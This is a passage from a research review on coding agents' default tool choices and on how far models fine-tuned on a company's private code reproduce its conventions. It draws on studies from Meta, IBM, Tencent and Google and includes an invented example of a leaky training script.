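All eight models used the same three libraries most: NumPy for numerical work, pandas for tables and Matplotlib for charts. No model used more than 39 libraries across all the tasks. Models imported NumPy in 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution didn't use it. The prompt's instruction to use a library may have encouraged this, but other wordings produced similar preferences.

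The researchers also asked each model 100 times to start each of five new projects, such as a web server. They then looked for established libraries that the models preferred to alternatives with faster growth on GitHub, measured by how many users had bookmarked them:

| Type of work | Established library | Faster-growing alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | pandas, 58% of tasks | Polars, never |
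| Charts | Matplotlib, 57% of tasks | Plotly, one task |
| Web server | Flask, 88% of responses | FastAPI, 9% |
| Distributed computing | Dask, 52% of responses | Ray, 16% |

The table comes from a search for cases that fit this pattern, so it doesn't show how often models prefer established libraries in general. Individual models can also differ from the averages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, chose FastAPI slightly more often than Flask.

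When the request didn't specify a language, the models used Python for 90 to 97% of ordinary programming tasks. Twist and colleagues then tested eight models on five projects for which Python is a poor fit, mainly because it runs slowly and handles parallel work badly. Python was the most common language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project (58%), and no model ever used Rust, a fast language built for such work. Seven of the eight models used Python most often for a trading platform that had to respond with minimal delay.

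When asked to rank languages for the same projects, the models put the language they used most in first place in only 7 of the 40 cases. Looking at the code a model writes is therefore a better way to find out its defaults than asking it.

### What Claude Code picks, and what it builds itself

Much of the evidence on newer agents comes from Amplifying, a company that sells such measurements to makers of developer tools and, according to its *For Investors*, also offers them to investors. The company benefits if people believe that agents decide which tools succeed, but it publishes its data.

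*What Claude Code Actually Chooses* (Ong and Vikati, February 2026) reports on 2,430 responses from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The 100 open-ended requests, such as "add user authentication", covered 20 kinds of tool. Claude Code worked on four small starter projects, with three Claude models and three runs of each. Claude also read the responses and identified the main choice in 2,073 of them, so its own biases may have affected the count.

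In several categories the choices were almost uniform. Claude Code picked GitHub Actions for automated testing and release in 94% of cases and Stripe for payments in 91%. It chose the hosting service Vercel for every JavaScript website. The three models had the same top choice in 18 of the 20 categories, and rewording a request left the top choice unchanged about 76% of the time. Other categories had no clear default, such as sending live updates to users, where the most common answer accounted for only 21%.

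Claude Code's most common choice overall was to write the feature itself rather than use an existing tool, which it did in 12% of cases. Amplifying later repeated the requests with newer models. Its *What Fable Actually Chooses* (July 2026) reports that this share was 21.4% for Claude Fable 5 and 20.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 11 to 14% for the three earlier models. The change was largest for caching, which means keeping recent results in memory for reuse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never wrote its own cache, while Fable 5 did so in 57% of cases. All 16 of Fable 5's caches came with a note that named Redis, the usual tool, as a later replacement.

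Custom code matters here because it contains many more open choices than a call to Stripe. An agent that writes its own cache has to choose names, a file layout and a time limit. Given the same request to add caching, Sonnet 4.5 proposed keeping entries for five minutes, and Fable 5 set a default of 30 seconds. Amplifying counted tools, not settings like these, so its figures don't show whether a model repeatedly picks the same time limit. If it does, a company's private habits would have more chances to appear in this kind of code than in the choice of a payment service.

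### Where the defaults come from

Models may choose the tools they saw most often in training. Ong's *How AI Coding Agents Actually Choose Your Stack* describes training data as the biggest influence. But Ong and Vikati acknowledged in their February report that they couldn't separate the effect of a tool's frequency from that of its quality, since good tools tend to be popular.

How often a tool appears in past code doesn't explain the results well either. Claude Code never chose Redux or Express as its main answer, and it chose Jest for only 4% of testing requests. All three were standard JavaScript tools for years, so public code must contain a great many examples of them. Twist and colleagues note that Python only became the leading language on GitHub in 2024, so an even sample of GitHub's code would probably contain a smaller share of Python than the models' answers did. They suspect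 that model developers include extra Python in the training data or encourage it in later training.

For database access in a JavaScript project, Sonnet 4.5 chose the older library Prisma 79% of the time, while Opus 4.6 always chose its newer rival, Drizzle. Ong and Vikati attributed such shifts to more recent training data. But Amplifying's July report lists the same training cutoff for both models, August 2025, so a later cutoff can't explain the change. The two models may still have trained on different mixtures of data.

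Later training on feedback may also influence which tools a model chooses. Amplifying compared answers to 248 prompts from Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, which share a training cutoff of January 2026. The models agreed 95% of the time on whether to build something or adopt a tool, but only 80% of the time on the exact choice. Different feedback could explain why their brand preferences differ, but so could differences in model size or training data.

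Feedback during training might also have encouraged custom code. In one case, Fable 5 wrote its own login system instead of using Supabase, an outside service, and explained that Supabase required an account only the user could create. Agents that practise in closed environments face the same obstacle on every task, so they would mostly earn rewards for code that works without outside services. This is a guess, because neither Amplifying nor Twist and colleagues varied how the models were trained.

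The standing instructions that an agent's software gives the model are easier to examine. They are called the system prompt, and the user normally doesn't see them. Ong calls Claude Code's system prompt neutral because it recommends no particular tools and tells the model to follow the project's existing habits. But it also tells the model never to assume that a library is available, which could push the model towards writing its own code. Twist and colleagues found strong defaults even without a system prompt, so models don't need one to develop them.

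The software around the model could also favour certain tools. Claude Code's source leaked in March 2026, and Ong and Vikati, in *Claude Code's Leak*, searched it for the names of other companies' products. They found more than 120 companies, mostly in code that formats output or identifies where the agent is running, and concluded that none of this changes what Claude recommends. One list lets Claude Code read certain documentation sites without being given an address. It includes the sites for Redux, Jest and Express, which Claude Code rarely or never picks, so being listed isn't enough to make a tool a default.

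The surrounding project has the clearest effect, because Amplifying varied it directly. Fable 5's most common choice differed between projects in 13 of the 20 categories. For example, it deployed every website built with the Next.js framework on Vercel, but most often chose Docker for a Python service. Some of this variation is unavoidable, since many tools work with only one language. Twist and colleagues cite early evidence that agents use a wider range of libraries in established repositories.

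The language of a question can change which vendors an agent recommends. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Kimi K3 & GLM-5.2 Actually Choose*, put 60 questions to three agents in both English and Chinese. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, recommended a vendor that mainly serves China in 3% of its answers to the English questions and 49% of its answers to the Chinese ones. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figure rose from 1% to 24%. The models seem to have inferred where the user was and adjusted their choices. A model trained on a company's private code might similarly use the company's conventions more often when a request resembles one from its own engineers, although this experiment didn't test that.

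### Do agents favour their makers' tools?

If training on internal code noticeably affects which tools agents choose, agents from different companies should differ in ways that match what those companies use. Ong (2026), in *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)*, gave the same 60 questions about the same five projects to Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.3 (the coding agent, not the older model behind early Copilot). The two agents had the same most common choice in 7 of 12 categories, and in six of those it was custom code.

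The table also includes figures for two Python tools, Ruff and uv, from a separate study, Ong and Vikati's *The Tools OpenAI Agreed to Buy* (2026). These figures cover seven categories of Python tools, while those for Bun and Statsig are shares of answers in one category each.

| Tool | Company link | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bun, which runs JavaScript programs | Anthropic owns it | 63% | 13% |
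| Statsig, which switches features on for selected users | OpenAI owns it | 0% | 27% |
| Ruff, which checks and formats Python code | OpenAI agreed to buy its maker | 49% | 45% |
| uv, which installs Python packages | OpenAI agreed to buy its maker | 28% | 28% |

There are problems with reading the Bun and Statsig results as signs of company influence. The Bun figures come from only 30 answers per agent, covering ten combinations of question and project. According to Amplifying's slides for *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)*, Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, four months after Opus 4.6's training cutoff, so the model couldn't have learned about the purchase from its training data.

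*Claude Code Source Code Leaked* (AkitaOnRails, 2026) notes that Claude Code comes packaged with Bun, so Anthropic's use of Bun might matter more than its ownership of it. But the model can also influence the company's choices. Ong quotes Boris Cherny, Claude Code's founding engineer, on how the team chose its tools: "We picked a stack the model was already fluent in." If a company builds its products with the tools its model already prefers, the model's choices will match the company's even if the model has never seen the company's code.

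Anthropic's use of Statsig would make Claude Code more likely to choose it, while Statsig's ownership would make that less likely. According to an earlier version of Anthropic's *Data usage*, Claude Code sent its usage metrics to Statsig and its error reports to Sentry. According to a later version, Anthropic collects the metrics itself and still uses Sentry for errors. Although Anthropic had built Statsig into Claude Code, Claude Code never made it its first choice. It could name the product, and did so in 28% of its answers about feature switches. Its failure to choose Statsig first is only weak evidence against an imprint, because Anthropic's documentation describes Statsig as a service for metrics, while the questions were about feature switches. Claude also may not have trained on Claude Code's source at all.

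A model can prefer Statsig without having a link to OpenAI. Ong and Vikati looked at 48 prompts on which Claude and Codex reliably chose different tools. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, made by two Chinese companies, picked Statsig almost as often as Codex did. Claude may be unusual in avoiding it.

The near-tie on Ruff and uv doesn't settle the matter. OpenAI announced its purchase of their maker, Astral, in March 2026, when GPT-5.3 was already in use, so ownership could hardly have affected the model's training. Ruff and uv were also the standard choices by then, and they made up 75% of all picks in that study. When one tool dominates public code, agents from different companies probably converge on it, which makes a company's own habits hard to detect.

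Codex also favoured the internet company Cloudflare. For running code on servers close to users, it chose Cloudflare's service in 49% of answers, compared with 9% for Claude Code. OpenAI also has ties to Cloudflare. Amplifying reports that OpenAI's app-building agent, Dots, defaults to an OpenAI platform powered by Cloudflare. But Codex may not have learned this preference from internal code, because its published answers in the comparison link to current web pages, including Cloudflare's documentation, while Claude Code's do not. Some of the differences between the agents may therefore come from what Codex read while answering rather than from what either model had already learned.

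The most one-sided result came when Ong and Vikati asked which company's language model to build into an app. Claude Code recommended Anthropic in all 60 answers. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 never put their own makers first when asked in English, and Kimi K3 most often recommended Claude. But each model ran inside its maker's software, with instructions that the researchers couldn't see. One of Claude Code's answers began by assuming that the feature would use Claude, which suggests that something in its instructions or training had already narrowed the choice. A company can also deliberately teach a model about its products, so this result shows the maker's influence but isn't evidence that the model learned from private code.

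### Defaults in machine-learning code

For an AI lab, the most revealing defaults would be in code that trains models. Twist and colleagues included one such project, asking models to write the initial code for a deep-learning project. Such code can use TensorFlow, which Google created, or PyTorch, which Meta created. The table shows how often each model imported each library in 100 attempts.

| Model | TensorFlow | PyTorch |
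|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B (Meta) | 100% | None reported |
| GPT-4o-mini (OpenAI) | 97% | 3% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo (OpenAI) | 85% | 7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (Anthropic) | 75% | 25% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | None reported | 100% |

Of the other three models, Qwen 2.5 Coder and DeepSeek LLM always used TensorFlow, and Mistral 7B always used Keras, a library often used with TensorFlow.

Meta created PyTorch, yet its Llama model chose TensorFlow, a competitor's library, every time. Either Llama's training data contained little of Meta's own code, or the many public TensorFlow examples outweighed it. The two Claude models also had different defaults, although they were from the same company and generation. An outsider who tried to guess each lab's framework from its models' defaults would have been wrong about Meta and found conflicting evidence from the two Claude models.

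These models are now old. The experiment also recorded which libraries the code imported but not its optimizer (the method that adjusts a model's parameters), learning rate or other settings. Those settings would be harder to interpret than a library's name. A learning rate of 0.001 with the Adam optimizer reveals nothing about a lab, because that is PyTorch's default. An agent that runs its own experiments may also adjust the rate after seeing the results, so the final value would depend on the task as well as the agent's habits.

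A reference model would help to show whether a value was unusual, as with `tries=4` in the invented company's code. But an outsider still couldn't tell a learned convention from a quirk of the model without knowing what was in the lab's own code. The companies behind these commercial agents don't publish that information, whereas the training data is at least partly known for the models that Meta and IBM fine-tuned on private code.

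## Models fine-tuned on private code at Meta and IBM

Companies fine-tune models on their own repositories so that the models will call internal libraries and follow house style. The same behavior in a public model would be a leak. Because these companies measure how well the training worked, their results are some of the best evidence of how much a model learns of a private codebase's conventions.

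### Hidden lines from Meta's repository

Meta's engineers share one repository with billions of lines of code, and much of what they need to know is written down nowhere else. *AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale* (Murali, Maddila and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an engineer who wants to upload a table to Hive, a data warehouse, using Hack, Meta's own programming language. Meta built an autocomplete tool called CodeCompose to help with such problems. Its developers fine-tuned InCoder, a public model with 1.3 billion parameters, on tens of millions of internal files. They used only files that engineers had changed in the previous two years and left out deprecated code, so the model mostly learned Meta's current habits.

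The test used 20,000 other files, each with a short piece of code hidden. The hidden pieces averaged 39 characters. The model received the code before the gap, some of the code after it, and the file's full path. An answer counted only if it matched the hidden code exactly.

| Language | Public model | Fine-tuned, InCoder's original exercises | Fine-tuned, exercises modelled on the editor |
|---|---|---|---|
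| Hack | 14.2% | 37.8% | 57.7% |
| Flow (JavaScript) | 18.6% | 30.8% | 52.2% |
| Python | 23.1% | 35.5% | 48.8% |
| C++ | 23.4% | 24.2% | 40.0% |

According to the paper's summary, the final model did 1.4 to 4.1 times as well as the public one. The 1.4 was measured with BLEU, and the range for exact matches is 1.7 to 4.1.

Not all of this gain came from Meta's code. Both fine-tuned versions were trained on internal files, but by different methods. InCoder's original method hides random stretches of tokens. The new method hides code where the editor would ask for a suggestion, such as after a dot or an opening bracket, and includes the file's path. The test used the same format as the new method, so the better version had also been trained for the test. In C++, training on internal code with the original method added less than one percentage point. Meta didn't report a version trained on public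 code with the new method, so the gain can't be divided exactly between the code and the method. In Hack, a model that had seen little of the language would also improve just by learning it.

Murali and colleagues assigned each file to the training set or the test set by a number calculated from its path, so no file was in both. But two files from the same project could end up in different sets, and so could near-copies with different paths. The test therefore measures how well the model predicts a new file in a familiar repository. That is a reasonable way to look for conventions, though some of the exact matches may be boilerplate that engineers had copied from file to file.

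Comments from 70 engineers give a better idea of what the model had learned. One engineer couldn't remember the name of a global variable or where it was in the code, and CodeCompose filled it in. Another was using library functions with up to hundreds of possible arguments, and CodeCompose suggested the right one several times in a day. But engineers also complained that it made up less common function names and web addresses. This fits the experiments on repetition, in which models learned frequent strings well and rare ones poorly. Meta later moved CodeCompose to the larger CodeLlama-7B and fine-tuned that on internal data too, according to *Multi-line AI-assisted Code Authoring* (2024).

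### A logging call in IBM's house style

IBM's test was much smaller but stricter. In *Automated Customization of LLMs for Enterprise Code Repositories Using Semantic Scopes*, Finkler, Janssen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on the code of two IBM products, a database system with 13 million lines of C and C++ and a Java platform for managing buildings and equipment with 1.3 million lines. They cut the code into hundreds of thousands of training pairs, each made up of a stretch of code and the piece that completes it, such as the arguments of a function call or the body of an if-statement. A marker at the end of each completion taught the model to stop there.

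The products' developers helped choose 329 test cases from whole files that the researchers had kept out of training. The researchers also searched the training data to make sure it didn't contain the expected answers. They had found that when the training data included other parts of a test file, scores were higher than real users' experience justified, because code within one file is more alike than code in different files.

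In the paper's main example, the task was to fill in the arguments of a logging call from the database product. Finkler and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the whole file up to that point and a written instruction to complete the call. They compared its answer with one from a fine-tuned version of Granite, an IBM model with 8 billion parameters, which received code but no instruction.

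| Part of the call | Real code | Fine-tuned Granite | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | `PD_DEV` and `PD_STACK` | `PD_EXT` | Missing |
| Where the call is | `SQLT_rocmPLFSetPaths` | Same | Same |
| Two fixed zeros | `0, 0` | Same | Missing |
| Return code and log point | `rc, logPoint` | Same | Same |
| Severity | `PD_LEVEL_SEV` | `PD_LEVEL_ERR` | Missing |
| Markers around the optional values | `PD_3TUPLES_BEGIN`, `PD_3TUPLES_END` | Same | Missing |
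| Optional values | Two paths, a buffer length and a directory | Two paths and the buffer length | The directory |

Granite produced every required part in the right order, with usable values, in about a second. GPT-OSS-120B took up to 100 seconds for such requests and included so much other text that the researchers had to extract the code by hand.

Granite mistakenly chose a different severity level and different flags, which depend on how a programmer judges a particular error. Finkler and colleagues say that no model can reliably predict such choices unless the prompt specifies them. Granite had learned the form of a logging call and the permitted values, but it couldn't determine which value this call needed.

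Some of the vocabulary must have come from the file. GPT-OSS-120B had presumably never trained on this private code, but it wrapped its optional value in `PD_STRING`, as IBM's programmers do, so it probably copied the name from earlier in the file. Granite may have picked up some names in the same way. The researchers chose this single example to illustrate their method, so the results for all 329 cases matter more.

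### Where fine-tuning helped

Finkler and colleagues scored each answer by the number of single-character edits needed to turn it into the real code. Fine-tuning cut the average for logging calls in the database product from 9,783 edits to 144, but most of the 9,783 edits would delete surplus code, because the untuned model kept generating code past the end of the answer. The researchers therefore also scored only the best-matching beginning of each answer, which is a fairer test of what the model had learned about the code. The table gives these scores for Granite, and lower is better. "Retrieval" means that a program looked up similar code and added it to the untuned model's input.

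| What was missing | C/C++: untuned | C/C++: retrieval | C/C++: fine-tuned | Java: untuned | Java: retrieval | Java: fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging call | 347 | 170 | 129 | 40 | 39 | 29 |
| Other function call | 84 | 82 | 42 | 40 | 37 | 21 |
| Function body | 404 | 338 | 321 | 343 | 226 | 224 |
| Loop body | 284 | 301 | 238 | 142 | 146 | 153 |
| If-branch | 188 | 194 | 229 | 132 | 226 | 144 |
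| Else-branch | 186 | 171 | 189 | 60 | 58 | 78 |

The 226 for Java if-branches may be a copying error, since the paper prints the same scores for function bodies.

Fine-tuning helped most with function calls, where it cut the number of edits by half or nearly half. For logging calls, it cut edits by 63% in the database product and 28% in the Java product. The company's libraries and rules largely determine what the code for these calls looks like. Results for if-branches and else-branches got slightly worse in both products, probably because their content depends on what each program does. Granite therefore seems to have learned IBM's conventions much better than the logic of its programs.

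The other model, Llama 3.1 8B, fits this pattern less neatly. In the database product, it improved by 20% on function bodies but by only 2 to 6% on loops and else-branches. In the Java product, it also improved much on loops and else-branches, but the untuned version had done far worse on these than Granite. Most categories contained fewer than 40 test cases, so small differences mean little.

### Fine-tuning compared with retrieval

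The risk of leaks depends heavily on whether a company uses fine-tuning or retrieval. With retrieval, the private code stays in a database and the model doesn't change, so an outsider who uses the model without the database learns nothing about the company. Fine-tuning stores what the model has learned from the code in its parameters, so every copy of the model contains it.

At IBM, fine-tuning clearly beat retrieval, but a larger study at Tencent, which runs the messaging service WeChat, found the opposite. In *RAG or Fine-tuning?*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) either fine-tuned six models on 120,000 internal C++ files or used the files as a database for retrieval. In each of 50,000 test cases from other files, the models had to predict a line from the 20 lines before it.

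| Method | Lines predicted exactly, average of six models |
|---|---|
| Untuned model | 24.8% |
| Retrieval with CodeBERT | 24.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 44.2% |
| Retrieval with BM25 | 53.8% |
| Fine-tuning and BM25 together | 57.4% |

BM25 is an old search method that looks for shared words and gives more weight to rare ones. An internal name like `heronio` is rare, so BM25 easily finds other code that uses the same library. CodeBERT compares code by estimated meaning, and here it was no more useful than picking examples at random. *A Deep Dive into Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Code Completion* (2025), also based on WeChat's private code, found that word matching worked well with all the models it tested.

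IBM's retrieval relied on a small model designed to compare sentences, which probably explains much of its poor result. The Tencent test may also have favoured retrieval. Wang and colleagues removed duplicate files but, unlike IBM, don't report checking that the expected answer was absent from the other files. If the database contains the missing line, a good search can find it and give it to the model.

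The amount of code affected fine-tuning and retrieval differently. In three of the models, fine-tuning on the first 30,000 files raised the number of exact matches by about 65%. Going from 90,000 files to 120,000 added only about a third of a percentage point, while retrieval with BM25 gained more than two points. This is probably because fine-tuning mainly teaches a model recurring patterns, most of which already appear in a quarter of the codebase, while any additional file might contain the one example that retrieval needs. If so, a company can't do much to hide its conventions by leaving some repositories out of the training data.

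### The company's own code, or just more code

A fine-tuned model could outperform the original simply because it has trained on more code. Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2025) tested this possibility in *Why Personalizing Deep Learning-Based Code Completion Tools Matters*, studying 136 developers at Apache and Spring, two organizations that publish open-source Java software. Although the code is public, the researchers trained their main models from scratch without any code from the organization being tested, so that code was as new to the models as private code would be.

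In one study, researchers fine-tuned a small 60-million-parameter model on an organization's older code and tested it on completing each developer's 500 most recent additions. Fine-tuning improved the results for 93 of 100 Apache developers and 35 of 36 Spring developers. For these developers, exact matches rose by an average of 7.8 percentage points at Apache and 2.8 points at Spring. The improvement was statistically significant for 64% of all the developers.

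For the 20 most active developers, Giagnorio and colleagues trained another version on the same amount of additional Java code from unrelated projects. The table averages the results they report for these developers.

| Exact matches | Before extra training | Extra code from other projects | Extra code from the organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache, 10 developers | 31.7% | 36.0% | 41.7% |
| Spring, 10 developers | 21.8% | 21.9% | 24.8% |

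Fine-tuning on unrelated code did not improve results for Spring, and it accounts for a little under half of the gain for Apache. Fine-tuning on the organization's code gave significantly better results than fine-tuning on unrelated code for 12 of the 20 developers, and significantly worse results for none.

The developers who benefited far more than others had written a lot of boilerplate specific to their projects. In one case, a method had to fetch a value from a data collection. The model trained on that developer's earlier code correctly called `readProperty`, as the project did elsewhere. The general model could write Java well enough but hadn't learned this project's convention, so it suggested something else.

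A third experiment used Code Llama, a model with 7 billion parameters that had very likely trained on Apache and Spring code already. Fine-tuning on the organization's code still significantly improved its results for 11 of the 20 developers. Evidently, a model can train on a codebase in pre-training and still not follow its conventions as closely as it could. This is another reason to expect code to affect a model's output more when it is used late in training than in pre-training, though Giagnorio and colleagues didn't compare the two directly.

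### Every test supplied some of the company's code

All four studies tested models only on code that was already partly written, which limits their findings. At Meta, the model received the code around the gap and the file's path. At IBM it received the code before the gap, at Tencent the preceding 20 lines, and in the Apache and Spring tests the rest of the method. An outsider who opens an empty project supplies none of this. The general models from the previous section showed strong defaults in new projects, but none of the four studies tested whether a fine-tuned model would reproduce a company's conventions there.

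The surrounding code helps the model by providing names it can copy, which is partly why the public model at Meta got 14 to 23% of the answers right without training on internal code. The surrounding code also indicates which codebase the model is working in. A fine-tuned model might use `heronio` in a file that already imports it and use an ordinary public library everywhere else. The published success rates don't show whether this happens.

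Wang and colleagues have some indirect evidence that fine-tuning on a company's code also affects how a model answers requests unrelated to that code. After fine-tuning on Tencent's C++ files, their six models' average success rate on the Python problems in HumanEval fell from 44.7% to 34.0%. But the researchers don't describe the failed answers, so the models may just have become worse at Python rather than applying Tencent's habits to it.

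*To See is Not to Master* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the test closest to an outsider's request. In the test, models had to write code from a description of what it should do, using one of two recent public libraries they were unlikely to know. Full documentation of every function they needed helped only modestly. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, solved 8% of the tasks for one library on the first attempt without the documentation and 13% with it. In one failure, the model left out a conversion that the documentation clearly called for.

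Fine-tuning worked better. Zhang and colleagues had the models write practice tasks and solutions for each library, discarded the faulty ones, and trained the models on the rest. Success rates rose by 14 to 32 percentage points, depending on the model, the library and the number of attempts allowed. So a model can learn an unfamiliar library from training and use it to fulfill a written request. However, the test tasks were designed around the library, so they don't show that a model would choose `heronio` when any storage library would do. The practice tasks were also written to teach the library, and a company's repositories are much less tidy.

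### What happened at Samsung and Amazon

People often cite two news stories from 2023 as proof that private code has already leaked through training. Neither story establishes this.

In *Concerns turned into reality... As soon as Samsung Electronics unlocks ChatGPT*, Jeong (2023) reported three incidents in which Samsung employees entered company material into ChatGPT within 20 days of the semiconductor division allowing its use. One employee pasted in source code from a program for downloading equipment measurements and asked for help with an error. Another pasted in code for identifying faulty equipment, and a third submitted a meeting transcript. Samsung then limited the size of each question and later temporarily banned ChatGPT and similar tools.

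The risk was real because OpenAI said at the time that it could train on what users submitted (Gordon, 2023, *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots*). Bloomberg's *Samsung Bans Generative AI Use by Staff After ChatGPT Data Leak* (2023) reports that Samsung worried its data would be hard to delete from outside servers and that other users might eventually see it. None of the three reports says that anyone did. Jeong writes that the code became training data for OpenAI, but offers no evidence beyond OpenAI's general practice of using what people typed into ChatGPT. Samsung lost control of the code as soon as its employees sent it. Even if OpenAI did train on it, a program pasted in only once would be unlikely to reappear word for word.

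Business Insider's *Amazon warns employees not to share confidential information with ChatGPT* (2023) reports that an Amazon lawyer warned colleagues on Slack not to give ChatGPT confidential information, including code. The lawyer added, "I've already seen instances where its output closely matches existing material." The article doesn't include any of this output or the material it resembled, or specify whether the material was code.

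The timing also makes it unlikely that the resemblance came from training on employees' questions. The lawyer wrote in January 2023 or shortly before, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, and said that training on users' inputs might happen in "a further iteration" of the product. Amazon publishes extensive technical documentation, and candidates discuss its interview questions online, so ChatGPT could have produced something similar from public sources or by solving the same problem in the usual way. The remark is evidence of the lawyer's concern, but without the texts themselves and a reference model for comparison, it is not evidence that ChatGPT had learned Amazon's code.

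## Would a model trained on an AI lab's repositories give away its setup?

No published experiment appears to have tested this, so the answer has to come from an argument whose steps rest on very different amounts of evidence. For a lab's setup to leak through everyday coding work, five things must all be true:

1. The lab trains a model on its own code.
2. The model's weights (its learned parameters) retain the conventions in that code.
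3. Ordinary tasks bring the conventions out when the lab's repository isn't in view.
4. Someone who reads the output can recognize them.
5. What the reader recognizes is worth having.

The second premise has the most evidence behind it and the third the least.

### Labs that train on their own code

*Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (Kini, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) describes Gemini for Google, a version of the Gemini model for Google's own engineers. Late in pre-training, Google added about a trillion tokens of internal material, including code, code reviews, design documents, bug fixes, production logs and records of what engineers searched for while they worked. The paper doesn't specify whether this material included the code that trains Gemini.

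Google apparently keeps models trained on its internal code to itself. The Decoder's *Google builds elite team to close the coding gap with Anthropic* attributes this to the large difference between Google's code and public code, while heise's *Google forms "Strike Team" to improve its coding AI models* attributes it to the trade secrets the models contain. Both articles draw on the same report by the news site The Information, and both add that the internal models could help Google build better public ones. If an internal model wrote code used to train a public model, the public model could pick up some of Google's conventions. The strings that Liu and colleagues planted passed from a small model to larger ones in the same way.

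Meta trained an autocomplete model on its repository as early as 2023. Its newer programme also uses engineers' feedback. According to The Information's *How Meta Plans to Close the Gap with Anthropic and OpenAI in Coding* (2026), Meta vice president Maher Saba asked engineers across the company to write at least one code change a week, as part of a push to use its in-house agent, MetaCode. Meta also encourages them to fix the model's mistakes and submit the corrections, though the weekly target doesn't cover these. Saba said this feedback had already improved Muse Spark 1.1, and Meta plans to use the corrections in the later training of a model internally called "Watermelon".

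Corrections could teach a model internal conventions efficiently. An engineer working in Meta's repository would presumably replace a public library with the internal one or fix an outdated call, so each correction would mark a place where Meta's practice differs from everyone else's. Corrections also enter late in training, so little training follows that could overwrite what they teach.

The first premise therefore holds for Google and Meta, at least for product code. In what follows, it is an assumption for OpenAI and Anthropic, and for research code at any lab.

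### What stays in the weights

Fine-tuned models at Meta and IBM completed code in the house style, and Google found similar evidence in a larger experiment. In September 2025, Google randomly assigned 29,000 developers to ordinary Gemini or Gemini for Google without telling them which they had. Over seven working days, the internal version needed 23% fewer iterations per turn, and 17% more of the code that developers accepted remained in their final submissions. Those gains could come from many things besides conventions. Kini and colleagues give more direct evidence: ordinary Gemini needed significantly more turns to get internal build rules and imports right. Some developers looked for ways around the experiment to get the internal version back.

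The training format also put names and locations into the text. Each file in the code-completion data began with its full path, starting with `//depot/google3/`, the root of Google's repository.

Later training doesn't necessarily erase what a model picks up. Kini and colleagues included training examples with long written-out reasoning between actions, hoping to improve the model's reasoning. After the later stages of training, the model was worse at calling tools, which requires a precise format. A writing habit from the internal data had persisted and interfered with a skill those stages were supposed to teach.

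### An empty folder and 64 GPUs

Suppose that the invented company with the `heronio` library is an AI lab, and that it has released a model trained on all its repositories. A customer opens an empty folder and asks for a script to fine-tune an open model on support tickets, using 64 GPUs (the processors that do most AI training). A thoroughly leaky answer might begin like this:

```python
# heronrun --cluster heron-west --queue long --nodes 8 --gpus 8 tune.py
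import torch
import heronio

STORE = "/vol/heron/support/tickets-01"
ADAM = {"lr": 2e-5, "betas": (0.9, 0.95), "weight_decay": 0.1}
LAYOUT = {"data": 8, "tensor": 8}

def rate(step):
    if step < 1370:
        return step / 1370
    return 1.0 if step < 41200 else 0.31
```

An answer without leaks would use PyTorch's own launcher, save to a local folder and pick a textbook schedule. The table ranks the parts of the leaky script by how often each would appear in the lab's code. The counts are invented, and the ranking is extrapolated from studies of repetition, none of which tested training scripts.

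| Part of the script | Occurrences in the lab's code | Likely exposure |
|---|---|---|
| `import heronio` and calls to it | 10,000 | Highest |
| `heronrun` and its flags | 3,000 | High |
| Paths under `/vol/heron` | 3,000 | High for the root, low for a particular run |
| Optimizer settings | 1,000 | Moderate |
| Parallelism layout | 100 | Low to moderate |
| Schedule from one run | 3 | Very low |

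The import comes first because almost any program has to save something. The launcher's name and flags appear in every launch script and nowhere else, so fewer requests call for them. In a storage path, the root stays fixed while the team and run change, so the model would probably reproduce the root from its training and fill in the rest from the customer's request, as it does here with `support/tickets-01`.

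Among the optimizer settings, researchers change the learning rate (`lr`) from run to run but tend to leave the two `betas`, which control how much past corrections count, at whatever values the team settled on. The layout runs eight copies of the model on different data, with each copy split across eight GPUs. Layouts depend on the size of the model and of the job, so the lab would have many and might use this one only for jobs of about 64 GPUs.

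The schedule raises the learning rate for 1,370 steps, holds it until step 41,200 and then cuts it to 31% of the peak. If the lab used this schedule in only one run, the model would be unlikely to reproduce it. Salerno and colleagues' models completed few passages that had occurred only once, even when prompted with the true beginning of a file.

That objection to recipe leaks is sound for a run nobody cared about, but it is weaker for the lab's best model, whose schedule would soon be in more than three files. Colleagues would copy it into new configurations, argue about it in code reviews and cite it in design documents. A lab may train on all of those, as Google's example shows. Ten copies were enough for most of Liu and colleagues' planted details to leak, though their models had trained on much less data than a frontier model does.

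Parts of the setup would probably leak together. A model's own output becomes part of its context, so once it has written `import heronio`, the script looks more like a file from the lab and other internal names become more likely. If so, most answers would contain no internal names and a few would contain several.

### Whether an ordinary request is enough

The 64-GPU request makes a leak more likely because few people outside large companies write launch scripts for jobs of that size. The likelihood depends on the lab's share of the training examples that resemble the request. If the training data contained 2,000 public scripts of this kind and 3,000 of the lab's, a model that simply matched those frequencies would write the lab's version three times out of five. For a request to build a web page, the lab's share would be close to zero. The real shares are unknown, and most models don't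 just match frequencies.

The closest published evidence comes from tests of Gemini for Google on public programming problems, where the model had no Google repository to look at. Kini and colleagues compared two ways of adding Google's internal material. They first trained a finished Gemini model on it, and later started from an earlier point in pre-training and mixed in some of Gemini's original data.

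| Problems solved | Ordinary Gemini | First attempt | Earlier start, mixed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data science | 45.8% | 11.9% | 39.0% |
| Code from a written request | 74.6% | 36.3% | 70.3% |
| Competitive programming | 16.6% | 1.3% | 12.0% |

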